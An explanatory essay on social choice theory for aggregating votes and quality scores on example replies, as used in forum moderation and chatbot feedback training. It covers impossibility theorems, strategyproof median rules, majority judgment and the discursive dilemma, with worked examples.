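# Combining community votes on individual examples and combining quality scores

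## What a community vote on examples has to produce

A community can describe good behaviour by writing down principles, or by collecting cases and asking its members to judge them. An online forum might gather replies to newcomers and ask which ones other members should copy. A company training a chatbot might show people several answers and ask which ones the chatbot should learn from. Each case is a *demonstration*, or example for short, meaning a piece of behaviour, such as a reply to a prompt, that somebody puts forward as something to imitate or avoid.

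Members will disagree about some examples, so the community needs a procedure for combining their judgments into one. Social choice theory studies such procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France. The modern subject dates from 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which combinations of desirable properties any voting method could have, instead of comparing methods one at a time. A younger branch, judgment aggregation, deals with groups that must answer several connected questions. A court, for example, may have to decide whether a contract forbade an action, whether the defendant took that action, and whether the defendant is liable.

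Whether quality scores are easier to combine than votes on examples depends on what the voters write on the ballot and what the community needs from the vote. People often say scores are easier because you can average numbers but not verdicts.

### Three ballots

A voter can accept or reject a demonstration, rank it against other replies to the same prompt, or give it a *quality score*, which is a number on a fixed scale.

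These ballots carry different information. Accepting or rejecting replies sorts them into two piles without ordering the replies within each pile. A ranking orders the replies but doesn't show how good they are, since a voter who finds all five harmful still has to put one first. Scores show both order and quality. We can derive a voter's ranking (perhaps with ties) from their scores, and also the accepted replies once the voter names a pass mark, but we can't recover the scores from the ranking or the two piles.

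That would settle the matter in favour of scores if a 7 meant the same thing to everyone, but some voters grade more harshly than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats giving grades a common meaning as the key challenge for any method that uses them. Accept-or-reject ballots have a similar problem, because strict and lenient voters have different standards for accepting an example. Rankings avoid this problem. Arrow worked with rankings for a related reason. He thought it was meaningless to compare the strength of one person's preference with that of another's.

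Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) say in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a ballot should be natural to fill in, informative about what people value, and usable for its purpose. An open comment box is natural and informative, but hard to use for training an AI system. Asking people to sort replies alphabetically would be natural and usable, but would reveal nothing about their values. The usual ballot in chatbot training is a small ranking. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, annotators (the people who supply the judgments) typically see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and developers often break longer rankings down into such pairs. Other ballots can also work. Conitzer and colleagues mention training methods that use scores, and one, Kahneman–Tversky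 Optimization, that needs no paired comparisons.

### Three products

The simplest result of a community vote is a verdict on each example. The community can reach these verdicts by *example-by-example voting*, which decides each example only by the votes on that example. With ten examples, the community then doesn't have to vote on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of verdicts.

Sometimes the community wants a set of examples instead, such as five demonstrations for a moderators' handbook. Five excellent replies that all make the same point would make a poor set, so the value of including a reply can depend on which others are included. Conitzer and colleagues point to multi-winner voting rules, which select a fixed number of answers that best reflect what the voters want, and suggest that a chatbot could present those answers as a bulleted overview.

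The hardest thing to produce from the votes is a general rule, or a trained system, that must handle new cases. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways the training has to generalize: from the responses people judged to responses nobody has seen, from the chosen prompts to other prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. Even a good summary of the votes may not be enough, because people use the finished system, not the summary. A scoring model can combine judgments in a defensible way, and a chatbot that developers train against it can still lack the scoring model's virtues.

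Conitzer and colleagues consider having people vote on the systems themselves, with every possible setting of a network's internal parameters as an alternative, but dismiss the idea as conceptually intractable. So the community votes on examples and hopes that the result carries over to the system. How much a flaw in the combined result matters also depends on the product. Two contradictory verdicts may do little harm in an archive that people consult case by case, but a system that learns from the archive has to resolve the contradiction in a way that nobody has voted on.

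### Why social choice theory came to AI feedback

The standard way to train a chatbot on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of replies, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that predicts a score for any reply. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, the method assumes that everyone's answers reflect one true reward and that departures from it are noise. If half the annotators value blunt criticism and the other half dislike it, the fitted scores will be a compromise whose terms no one chose.

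In that sense, the training procedure is already an election. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot in the loss function", where the loss function is the quantity that training tries to minimize. Halpern and colleagues find that, with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the learned scores rank replies in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a reply one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, that aligning an algorithm is a problem of social choice once its decisions affect more than one person, and that the standard method largely sidesteps this problem.

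Conitzer and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, argue that developers should choose the rule openly and draw on a field that has studied such rules for decades. They expect this to produce a fairer system, better answers on factual questions (because a varied group is less likely to miss something important) and wider acceptance. Theirs is a position paper, and they report no experiment that tests these expectations. The case is also weaker for tasks on which evaluators mostly agree, where Halpern and colleagues grant that treating disagreement as noise has worked well. A voting rule also doesn't determine who gets a vote, which Conitzer and colleagues treat as a separate question.

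### The basic terms

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns everyone's votes or scores into one collective result. It must give a result for every possible combination of ballots. Even when just three voters each accept or reject one reply, there are eight combinations. A rule can assign either verdict to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Three familiar rules do most of the work. The *mean* adds the scores and divides by the number of voters: scores of 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 5. The *median rule* takes the middle score when all the scores stand in order, here 3. *Majority voting* accepts a reply if more voters accept it than reject it, so two acceptances outweigh one rejection. It is the median rule applied to yes-or-no votes: write 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and the middle value of 0, 1, 1 is 1. (With an even number of voters the middle can fall between two values,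 and the rule needs a tie-break.)

A *constraint* is an agreed link between items, so that judgments about some limit what one can consistently judge about others. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) give the example of a panel of experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Since GDP is the product of the other two, an expert who expects €100,000 per worker and 30 million workers must also expect a GDP of €3,000 billion. *Collective consistency* means that the group's combined judgments respect every agreed constraint, as each expert's own estimates do.

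A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can get a result they like better by misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who rate a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two think it deserves a 6. If all three report honestly, the mean is 5. The first person can lower the mean to 4, which is closer to their honest rating, by reporting 0. Under the median rule, reporting 0 doesn't help them, because the median is 6 either way. This assumes that each voter only wants the group's rating to be as close as possible to their honest rating.

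### Two impossibility theorems

Two results limit what any rule can do with rankings. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* defines a social welfare function as a rule that returns a group ranking of all the alternatives, and a social choice function as a rule that returns one winner. Arrow's theorem is about social welfare functions.

Arrow asked for a rule that accepts any rankings the voters submit and always returns a proper ranking, perhaps with ties. If every voter ranks one reply strictly above another, the group ranking must too. The group's ordering of any two replies must depend only on how the voters order those two. There must also be no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows. Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all of these conditions when there are at least two voters and at least three replies.

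Majority voting on pairs meets every condition except the requirement to always return a ranking. Suppose three voters rank replies P, Q and R as PQR, QRP and RPQ. Two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P, so the majority preferences form a cycle and give no ranking.

Arrow's theorem applies only when voters rank at least three alternatives, so it does not cover a single accept-or-reject vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that Arrow overlooked the possibility of letting people submit scores or grades, which offers a way around the theorem. If a community orders replies by their median scores, the order cannot be circular, and adding a new reply does not change the existing medians as long as voters keep their scores the same. This method requires voters to share an understanding of what the scores mean. The theorem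 is therefore a reason to prefer scores to rankings, but not to prefer scores to yes-or-no votes on single examples.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any voting rule that accepts all possible rankings, picks exactly one winner without using chance, and can produce at least three different winners. Such a rule either has a dictator or sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport their ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s.

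Replacing rankings with scores does not remove this problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the voting result from a more general theorem about games, which does not require players to submit rankings. No nontrivial game can guarantee every player a strategy that is best whatever the others do and whatever the players want. This includes a vote in which people score the replies and the highest-scoring reply wins.

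Restricting either the outcomes or the preferences allows exceptions. Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two possible outcomes. The median rule is strategyproof when voters have *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that each voter has one best point on a line and, on either side of it, likes results less the further away they are. The dissenter who wanted a 3 was such a voter. The theorem also shows only that, for some combination of votes, a voter could gain by misreporting. Voters may know too little about one another to find that opportunity, or may prefer to be honest anyway.

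### Three replies and three voters

To compare the ballots, suppose a forum is judging three replies to the same post. Reply A contains blunt criticism, reply B contains unrequested advice, and reply C contains both. Three voters give each reply from 0 to 10 fault points, an inverted quality score where more points mean a worse reply. Each voter's points for C are the sum of their points for A and B, and each voter accepts a reply if they gave it at most 3 points.

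| | Reply A (blunt criticism) | Reply B (unrequested advice) | Reply C (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1: accept | 1: accept | 2: accept |
| Voter 2 | 1: accept | 5: reject | 6: reject |
| Voter 3 | 5: reject | 1: accept | 6: reject |

Voter 1 is relaxed about everything, voter 2 dislikes unrequested advice, and voter 3 dislikes bluntness. The points also give rankings. Voter 1 has A and B tied ahead of C, voter 2 puts A first, then B, then C, and voter 3 puts B ahead of A.

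In the example, the points must satisfy C = A + B, and the votes must accept C exactly when they accept both A and B. All three voters satisfy both constraints, but the sum and the pass mark guarantee only part of the constraint on votes. Anyone who accepts C must also accept A and B, because points are never negative, so if C has at most 3 points, A and B each have at most 3 too. But a voter can accept A and B and still reject C, for example by giving A and B 2 points each, which gives C 4. The forum therefore has to adopt a policy that anyone who accepts both A and B must accept C, for instance by agreeing that two tolerable faults remain tolerable together. The votes then have the same structure as the court case, where the defendant is liable exactly when the contract forbade the action and the defendant took it. Every voter follows the policy, but taking a majority vote on each reply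 separately produces a result that violates it.

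## Combining scores on a single item by mean or median

The forum can judge reply A without considering its links to B and C. The three voters gave it 1, 1 and 5 fault points. The mean is 2.33 and the median is 1, so with a pass mark of 3 the forum accepts A under either rule. But the rules rest on different assumptions about the scale, and an exaggerated vote affects them differently.

### What averaging assumes

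A mean depends on the distances between scores, so it is meaningful only if the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5 and is the same size for every voter.

Dietrich and List compare temperature with the severity of earthquakes. If experts average their temperature estimates in Celsius and convert the result to Fahrenheit, they get the same answer as if they had converted first. For earthquakes, the mean can depend on whether experts use a linear or a logarithmic scale. Suppose two experts estimate severities of 10 and 1,000. The mean is 505. On a scale that counts powers of ten, the estimates are 1 and 3, and their mean of 2 corresponds to a severity of only 100. The median avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the estimates. With three experts, the middle estimate is the same on both scales. The median also works for verbal grades such as "poor", "fair"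 and "good", which can't be added.

The quality of a reply has no natural unit, so voters may use the same scale differently. Suppose a strict reviewer reports a reply's true quality and a lenient one adds 5 points. Each reads one of two replies, whose true qualities are 4 and 2. If the strict reviewer reads the better reply, it gets a 4 and the worse reply gets a 7, so the worse reply scores higher. If the lenient reviewer reads the better reply, the scores are 9 and 2, and the better reply scores higher. When replies are assigned to reviewers at random, picking the higher score therefore identifies the better reply only half the time.

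Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, study a general form of this problem, in which each reviewer may distort the scale in any way that still gives better items higher scores. They prove that with two items and one reviewer for each, no deterministic method is guaranteed to beat a coin toss at picking the better item. Comparing the two means or medians has no such guarantee either, however many people score each item, because every new reviewer adds another unknown scale.

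The size of the gap between the scores still helps identify the better reply. In the example, the gap is 3 points when it favours the worse reply and 7 points when it favours the better one. Whenever the two possible assignments of reviewers favour different replies, the gap is wider in the one that favours the better reply, because each reviewer would give that reply more points than the worse one. Wang and Shah therefore pick the higher-scoring item with a probability that rises with the gap. With one of the formulas they suggest, the method is right 53% of the time in the example, and they prove that it is right more than 50% of the time under every possible distortion. When reviewers do share a scale, the method is less accurate than picking the higher score. In a simulation of that case, it made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while picking the higher score would have made none.

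Few communities would want to decide a verdict partly at random. The alternative is to estimate each reviewer's harshness and correct for it, but this requires many scores per reviewer and a good guess about how the scores are distorted. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried correcting scores this way and "generally found it significantly harmful".

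If every voter scores every reply, a voter who adds 2 fault points to everything raises all the means equally. This doesn't change their order, but it can still push a reply over the pass mark. A voter who uses the whole scale also has more influence on the order of the means than one who stays between 4 and 6.

### How the scale affects a trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how reducing scores to yes-or-no votes affects a chatbot. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. Each reply had about three raters, who disagreed in 85% of cases. They then trained seven language models on different versions of the toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' replies became.

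| Version of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all ratings kept | 0.242 |
| Three-point scale, all ratings kept | 0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | 0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average per reply | 0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote per reply | 0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one rater's rating per reply | 0.146 |
| Five-point scale, only unanimous replies kept | 0.039 |

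The five-point scale did 22% better than the two-point one. The researchers created the two-point answers by collapsing the five-point ones and discarding the neutral ones, so the two-point version had less data. People who must choose between two buttons might also think differently about the choice.

Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative, because both reduce each reply's ratings to a single rating. Averaging did much better. But the raters chose among five grades rather than voting to accept or reject, so three raters could easily give three different answers. None of the versions used the median. The experiment also measured success by how far toxicity fell, as scored by another language model, and not by whether the trained model does what the raters collectively wanted.

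### Galton's ox

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at an English agricultural fair, where about 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198 pounds, an error of 0.75%. The mean, which Galton later gave as 1,197 pounds, was even closer, although people often cite the result in favour of the median.

The ox example illustrates robustness better than accuracy. If one person had guessed a million pounds, the mean would have risen by about 1,250 pounds, roughly the weight of the ox, while the median would have moved by at most one place in the ordered list of guesses.

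Dietrich and List prove that the median gets more reliable as a group grows, provided that people judge independently and have the same pattern of errors. Each person must also have a better than even chance of not guessing too high, and likewise of not guessing too low. Both can hold at once because an exact guess is neither too high nor too low. If people tend to err in one direction, using another percentile, such as the 40th, can correct for it.

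No instrument can measure how good a reply is. Where scores express taste, there is no true value for the group to approach, so this theorem doesn't apply. Dietrich and List offer a different, democratic justification for the median. With an odd number of voters, it is the only score that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low.

The median for reply A is at most 3 exactly when at least two of the three voters gave it at most 3 points, that is, when a majority accepts it. So if the forum only wants a verdict on one reply, taking the median score gives the same answer as a majority vote. The only practical advantage of collecting scores is that the forum can change the pass mark later without asking everyone again.

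### Why exaggeration works on the mean

Voter 3 thinks that A deserves 5 fault points and finds a mean of 2.33 too low. If voter 3 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 4 and the forum rejects A, although the other two voters wanted to accept it. The median is 1 whether voter 3 reports 5 or 10.

An example with three voters shows why the median is strategyproof in general. Suppose two voters have given a reply 2 and 6 points. If the third voter's score is between 2 and 6, it becomes the median. A score below 2 makes the median 2, and one above 6 makes it 6. The third voter can therefore choose any result within the range set by the other two.

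If the third voter's ideal result is 4, an honest report gives 4. If it is 9, an honest report gives 6, which is the best result the voter can get, because a voter with single-peaked preferences likes results less the further they fall below the ideal. Reporting 10 would also give 6, and reporting anything under 6 would give a worse result. Honesty is best whatever the range is, so the voter doesn't need to know what the others reported. With more voters (still an odd number), the two middle reports among the others set the range in the same way.

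The argument fails for a voter whose preferences have more than one peak. For example, a voter who wants a clear signal might like 10 best, 0 second best and 5 least. If the other two voters report 0 and 5, an honest report of 10 makes the median 5, while a report of 0 makes it 0, which this voter prefers.

### Moulin's theorem

The ordinary median belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules, which Moulin (1980) described completely in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. His theorem concerns voters with single-peaked preferences and rules that treat all voters alike and use only their ideal points. As Weymark (2011) explains in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of the *n* real votes and *n* + 1 fixed votes, known as phantom votes. If the rule must also be efficient, meaning that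 it never picks a result when another would suit every voter better, *n* − 1 phantom votes are enough.

For the forum's three voters, an efficient rule therefore has two phantoms. Their positions make a large difference to reply A.

| Phantom votes | All five votes in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0, 1, 1, 5, 10 | 1 (the ordinary median) |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 5 | 1 (always the lowest report) |
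| 10 and 10 | 1, 1, 5, 10, 10 | 5 (always the highest report) |
| 3.33 and 6.67 | 1, 1, 3.33, 5, 6.67 | 3.33 |

A forum that wants any one member to be able to block a reply can put both phantoms at 10 without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate. No placement of the phantoms reproduces the mean, so the theorem implies that averaging is not strategyproof.

The last row spaces the phantoms evenly along the scale. In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) call this rule the uniform median and prove that it is the only strategyproof rule that is also proportional. A rule is proportional if, when everyone votes 0 or 10, the result matches the share of voters at 10, as the mean does. The uniform median is a compromise for communities that want minority votes to affect the result, as they do with the mean, but worry that voters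 will exaggerate. It changes the verdict in the forum example, because 3.33 is above the pass mark.

### When everyone exaggerates

Voters 1 and 2 want a result of 1, but voter 3's exaggeration has raised the mean to 4, so each can respond by cutting their report to 0. The mean then falls to 3.33. These reports form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no voter can get a result they prefer by changing only their own report. A is now rejected, although it was accepted when everyone reported honestly.

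The 3.33 is the result of the uniform median, as a theorem by Renault and Trannoy (2003) implies. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* proves that averaging has exactly one equilibrium result, and that in equilibrium most voters report one end of the scale or the other. When all votes count equally, the result is the median of the voters' ideal points and a set of evenly spaced numbers that act as phantom votes. A community could therefore get the same score from honest ballots by using the uniform median, and no one would have to guess how the others will vote.

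*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) examines how far strategic voting can move the mean. When the honest mean of a large group is in the middle of the scale, the equilibrium result differs from it by at most about a fifth of the scale, or 2.1 points out of 10. The gap is close to this limit if 71 of 100 voters want 7.1 and the other 29 want 0. The honest mean is then about 5, but in equilibrium the 71 all report 10, the others report 0, and the mean is 7.1. The gap can be wider when the honest mean is nearer one end of the scale. If half the voters want 5 and the other half want 0, the honest mean is 2.5, but the equilibrium result is 5.

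Real voters may not go that far. Renault and Trannoy cite an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori (2010) that found no strong misreporting and a result between the honest and strategic ones. They also argue for the mean on principle. If one voter moves up by 2 points and another moves down by 2, the mean doesn't change, so it reflects how far apart people are. In a group split between the two ends of the scale, the median falls at the larger camp's end, while the mean falls between the two ends even when everyone exaggerates. When items are linked by a sum, as the forum's points are, the mean also preserves that sum.

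The median also has a strategic weakness. Nunez and Xefteris (*Implementation via approval mechanisms*) note that if every voter reports the same score, no single voter can change the median, whatever that score is. All three forum members could report 10 for reply A, and none of them would gain by being the only one to switch to an honest score. This can happen even though the median is strategyproof, which means only that a voter never does worse by reporting honestly.

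### Majority judgment

In majority judgment, an election method that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed in 2007, voters give each candidate a verbal grade such as "excellent", "good" or "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. If several candidates share that median, the method removes one median grade at a time from each of them until their medians differ.

Voters may agree more on what words mean than on what numbers mean, and the method doesn't need to assume that the steps between grades are equal. Balinski and Laraki also prove that choosing by the highest median minimizes the share of voters who have a reason to be dishonest. Some voters still have one, because the median protects a score from exaggeration when voters care about that score, but in an election they care about who wins.

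Two more replies, D and E, show the difference. These are ordinary quality scores, so higher is better.

| | Reply D | Reply E |
|---|---|---|
| First voter | 4 | 0 |
| Second voter | 6 | 5 |
| Third voter | 7 | 9 |
| Median | 6 | 5 |

D wins, although the third voter prefers E. If that voter reports 0 for D, D's scores become 0, 4 and 6, its median falls to 4, and E wins.

Critics of majority judgment, including Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, also object to what is known as the no-show paradox. If two more people add their votes to the honest scores, each giving D a 10 and E a 9, the median for D rises from 6 to 7, but the median for E rises from 5 to 9. E now wins because two people who prefer D voted. This cannot happen with the mean, since a voter who gives D more points than E always adds to D's lead. Balinski and Laraki reply that such cases would be rare in practice.

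Ties are another difficulty, because with only a handful of grades, many candidates will share a median, and the tie-break then decides the election. In one constructed example with seven political camps, five candidates tie at "good", and the left's candidate wins the tie-break, although more voters grade the centrist above that candidate than below. Later variants break ties differently, and the centrist wins under one of them. These objections are serious for a forum that wants to pick the best of several replies, but they matter much less for one that only wants to grade each reply against a standard, because the replies then don't compete.

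### What demonstrations lack

Unlike scores, demonstrations often have no meaningful midpoint. If one driver steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their steering would send the car straight into it.

This problem arises when engineers train robots to copy people. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, taught humanoid robots to load a dishwasher and wipe a whiteboard from recordings of human operators. The usual training method minimizes the squared distance between the robot's action and the recorded one. The mean is the value with the smallest total squared distance from a set of numbers, so a robot trained on several good ways of doing a task tends to learn their average, which may not work at all. Qi and colleagues instead had the robot generate several candidate actions, predict a score for each and carry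 out the highest-scoring one. This worked better than the usual method.

Taking the median would only partly solve the problem. If two drivers steer 30 degrees left and one steers 30 degrees right, the median is 30 degrees left, which is safe. But the drivers' preferences aren't single-peaked, since someone who wants to go left would rather go right than straight ahead. The proof that no one gains by misreporting their preference therefore doesn't apply. Written replies also have no natural order, so they have no median.

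The community can still average numbers about the demonstrations. If "steer left" has a mean score of 7 and "steer right" has a mean score of 6, it can choose left. It can do the same with yes-or-no votes, because the share of voters who accept a reply is the mean of their votes, written as 1s and 0s. The community can use either scores or votes to judge demonstrations without blending them, so the impossibility of averaging demonstrations is no reason to prefer scores. It could also choose between left and right at random, in proportion to the votes, and every drive would still be safe.

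### The Chichilnisky–Heal theorem

A theorem from topology, the mathematics of shapes under stretching and bending, identifies the spaces of opinions in which something like an average exists. Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, looked for rules with three properties. Such a rule must be continuous, so tiny changes in people's opinions never make the result jump. It must be anonymous, so it doesn't matter who holds which opinion. If everyone agrees, the result must be their shared opinion.

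*Topological social choice* (Lauwers, 1999) gives the exact condition. If the space of opinions is connected, so that one can move gradually from any opinion to any other, and can be built from simple pieces, with finitely many of each dimension, then a rule with the three properties exists for every number of voters if and only if the space is *contractible*. This means that the space can shrink gradually to a single point without leaving itself. A scale from 0 to 10 is contractible, and the mean is such a rule. A circle is not contractible, because of the hole in its middle.

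Compass directions form a circle, so averaging their degrees can mislead. The average of 1° and 3° is 2°, which is correct. But if the first direction shifts slightly, from 1° to 359°, the average jumps to 181°, which is almost the opposite direction.

No other formula can avoid this. Suppose two people start out facing north and turn clockwise together through a full circle. They agree throughout, so the group's direction must also make one full turn. Now suppose they turn one after the other. One can change the first schedule into the second gradually, and a whole number of turns can't change gradually, so the group's direction must still make one full turn in total. By anonymity, each person's turn must contribute the same whole number of turns to that total, which is impossible because one is not twice a whole number.

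*On the Topological Social Choice Problem* (Weinberger, 2002) shows that if a connected space of essentially finite complexity has a rule for even one fixed number of voters, two or more, the space must be contractible, so a community can't avoid this requirement by choosing a convenient number of voters.

The theorem doesn't apply to every vote on examples. Suppose the safe ways round the obstacle are to steer between 20 and 60 degrees left or between 20 and 60 degrees right. The theorem requires a connected space, and these two ranges are separate. A suitable rule here is to take a majority vote on the side, with ties going left, and then average the angles of the drivers who chose the winning side. A small change in anyone's angle changes the result only slightly, because no small change moves a driver from one side to the other.

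The options are separate from one another when people choose from a finite list of written replies or decide whether to accept one. Lauwers notes that continuity then rules nothing out, because there are no tiny changes to consider. Majority voting on a single reply satisfies all three conditions as long as the tie-break doesn't depend on who voted which way.

Nick Baigent tried to make the theorem work in finite cases by replacing continuity with the requirement that, roughly, smaller changes in the votes should not produce larger changes in the result. Huang reports that this condition also conflicts with anonymity and respect for unanimity, but questions whether the condition is reasonable. If unanimous votes to accept and to reject must both prevail, then switching the ballots one at a time from all accepting to all rejecting has to reverse the verdict at some single ballot.

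## Accepting or rejecting examples one at a time

Under example-by-example voting, the forum takes a separate majority vote on each of its three replies.

| | Reply A (blunt criticism) | Reply B (unrequested advice) | Reply C (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| Voter 2 | accept | reject | reject |
| Voter 3 | reject | accept | reject |
| Majority | accept | accept | reject |

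The majority verdicts break the forum's policy that C is acceptable exactly when A and B both are, so no member who follows the policy could agree with all three. This happens because a different pair of voters decides each reply, and nobody belongs to all three pairs. A moderator judging a new reply with both faults could cite the archive for either decision.

### The contradiction depends on the constraint

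Without the policy, the same three verdicts are consistent, because two faults that are tolerable separately can together make an example fail. Many people think that two small faults can add up to a serious one. So the forum should ask whether it wants the policy before treating the result as an error. If the members adopted it only for tidiness, dropping it may be easier than changing how they vote.

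The fault points have a constraint of their own, C = A + B, and the two ways of combining them fare differently.

| | Reply A | Reply B | A + B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The means still add up, but the medians are off by 4 points. So collecting scores doesn't prevent contradictions if the forum takes medians, which protect each score from exaggeration.

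Averaging the scores doesn't prevent the forum from violating the policy either. With a pass mark of 3, means of 2.33, 2.33 and 4.67 lead the forum to accept A, accept B and reject C, as the majority did. The means satisfy the constraint on points, but this doesn't guarantee that the verdicts derived from them satisfy a constraint on verdicts.

### Which constraints averaging preserves

Each voter's points for C are the sum of their points for A and B, so the total for C is the total for A plus the total for B. Dividing all three totals by the number of voters gives averages that add up in the same way. The same argument works for any linear constraint (one that only multiplies scores by fixed numbers and adds them, such as C = 2A + B + 1) and for linear inequalities, such as "C has at least as many points as A".

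Averaging voters' scores can break a rule that one score must equal the product of two others. For example, if one voter reports 1, 1 and 1, and another reports 3, 3 and 9, the means are 2, 2 and 5, but 2 × 2 is 4. More generally, suppose one score must be a continuous function of the others, and voters may report any values within a range. Averaging two voters' scores always preserves this relationship only if the function's value at the midpoint of any two inputs is the average of its values at those inputs. Only linear functions have this property, so averaging can't guarantee any other relationship of this kind.

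Both the mean and the median fail in Dietrich and List's example of a panel of economic experts, where each expert's GDP estimate is the product of that expert's other two estimates.

| | GDP per worker (€) | Workers | GDP (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
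| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Mean | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

The median output per worker and the median number of workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. The means imply €3,090 billion, about €74 billion more than the mean GDP estimate. The means are inconsistent because the experts who expect more output per worker also expect fewer workers. If the two estimates were uncorrelated across the panel, the product of their means would equal the mean GDP estimate. The panel could also average the logarithms of the estimates, which turns the product into a sum. But then any constraint that is a sum, such as national GDP being the total of regional GDPs, would generally fail.

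Averages of yes-or-no votes can also satisfy linear constraints, but rounding the averages can break them. With votes written as 1s and 0s, the forum's policy is three inequalities: C is at most A, C is at most B, and C is at least A + B − 1. The shares of voters who accept the replies, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, satisfy all three. Majority voting rounds the shares to 1, 1 and 0, which breaks the third inequality. Rounding can cause the same problem with scores. If the forum rounds its mean fault points to whole numbers, it gets 2, 2 and 5, which no longer add up. An archive can keep its record consistent by publishing shares, such as "67% accept this reply", but the record may be inconsistent if the archive has to publish verdicts.

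### From the courtroom to a theorem

The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts with several judges. They sketched it in 1986 and developed it in 1993, according to *The Present and Future of Judgement Aggregation Theory* (Mongin, 2018). Their example is a version of the liability case, in which the defendant must pay damages if and only if a contract was valid and the defendant broke it. If three judges vote like the forum members, the defendant must pay when the court counts votes on each of the two issues and then applies the law, but not when it counts votes on the outcome.

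Kornhauser named the "doctrinal paradox" in 1992, but *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits earlier versions to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952. The paradox left Kornhauser and Sager with "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" (quoted in *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues*, 2010). In *The One and the Many*, they argue that neither way of counting is always better, and that judges who meet the paradox should choose between them deliberately.

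The philosopher Philip Pettit renamed the problem the "discursive dilemma" in 2001 and widened it to any group that decides connected questions. Mongin explains that this also shifted the emphasis from the lawyers' worry that two methods of counting could disagree to the contradiction within the full set of judgments the group accepts. Pettit's version suits votes on examples because the forum doesn't have to decide whether its verdict on C follows from its verdicts on A and B or the other way round.

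In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the fault extends beyond majority voting. No rule can accept every combination of consistent ballots, treat all voters alike, always return a complete, consistent set of judgments and also be *systematic*. A systematic rule gives the same result for the same pattern of votes, whichever judgment the votes concern.

The forum's ballots prove this for three voters. If we count "reject C" as a judgment, then accepting A, accepting B and rejecting C have two supporters each, so a systematic rule that treats voters alike must adopt all three or none. Adopting all three breaks the policy, and so does adopting none, which means rejecting A and B and accepting C.

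The proof works for larger groups too. With 101 voters, suppose 50 accept everything, one accepts only A, one accepts only B and 49 reject everything. Each of the three judgments then has 51 supporters, and the same choice arises.

A community might reasonably require more votes for a reply that combines two faults than for a reply with one, which would violate systematicity. Later theorems therefore replaced this condition with weaker ones.

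### When majority voting is safe

Whether a contradiction can occur depends on the smallest sets of judgments that clash. A set is *minimally inconsistent* if its judgments can't all be held consistently, but removing any one makes the rest consistent. For the forum, accepting A, accepting B and rejecting C form such a set, because all three together are inconsistent but any two are compatible.

Majority voting on each item is guaranteed to give consistent results exactly when no minimally inconsistent set has more than two members. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) calls this condition the median property, a name from work by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe.

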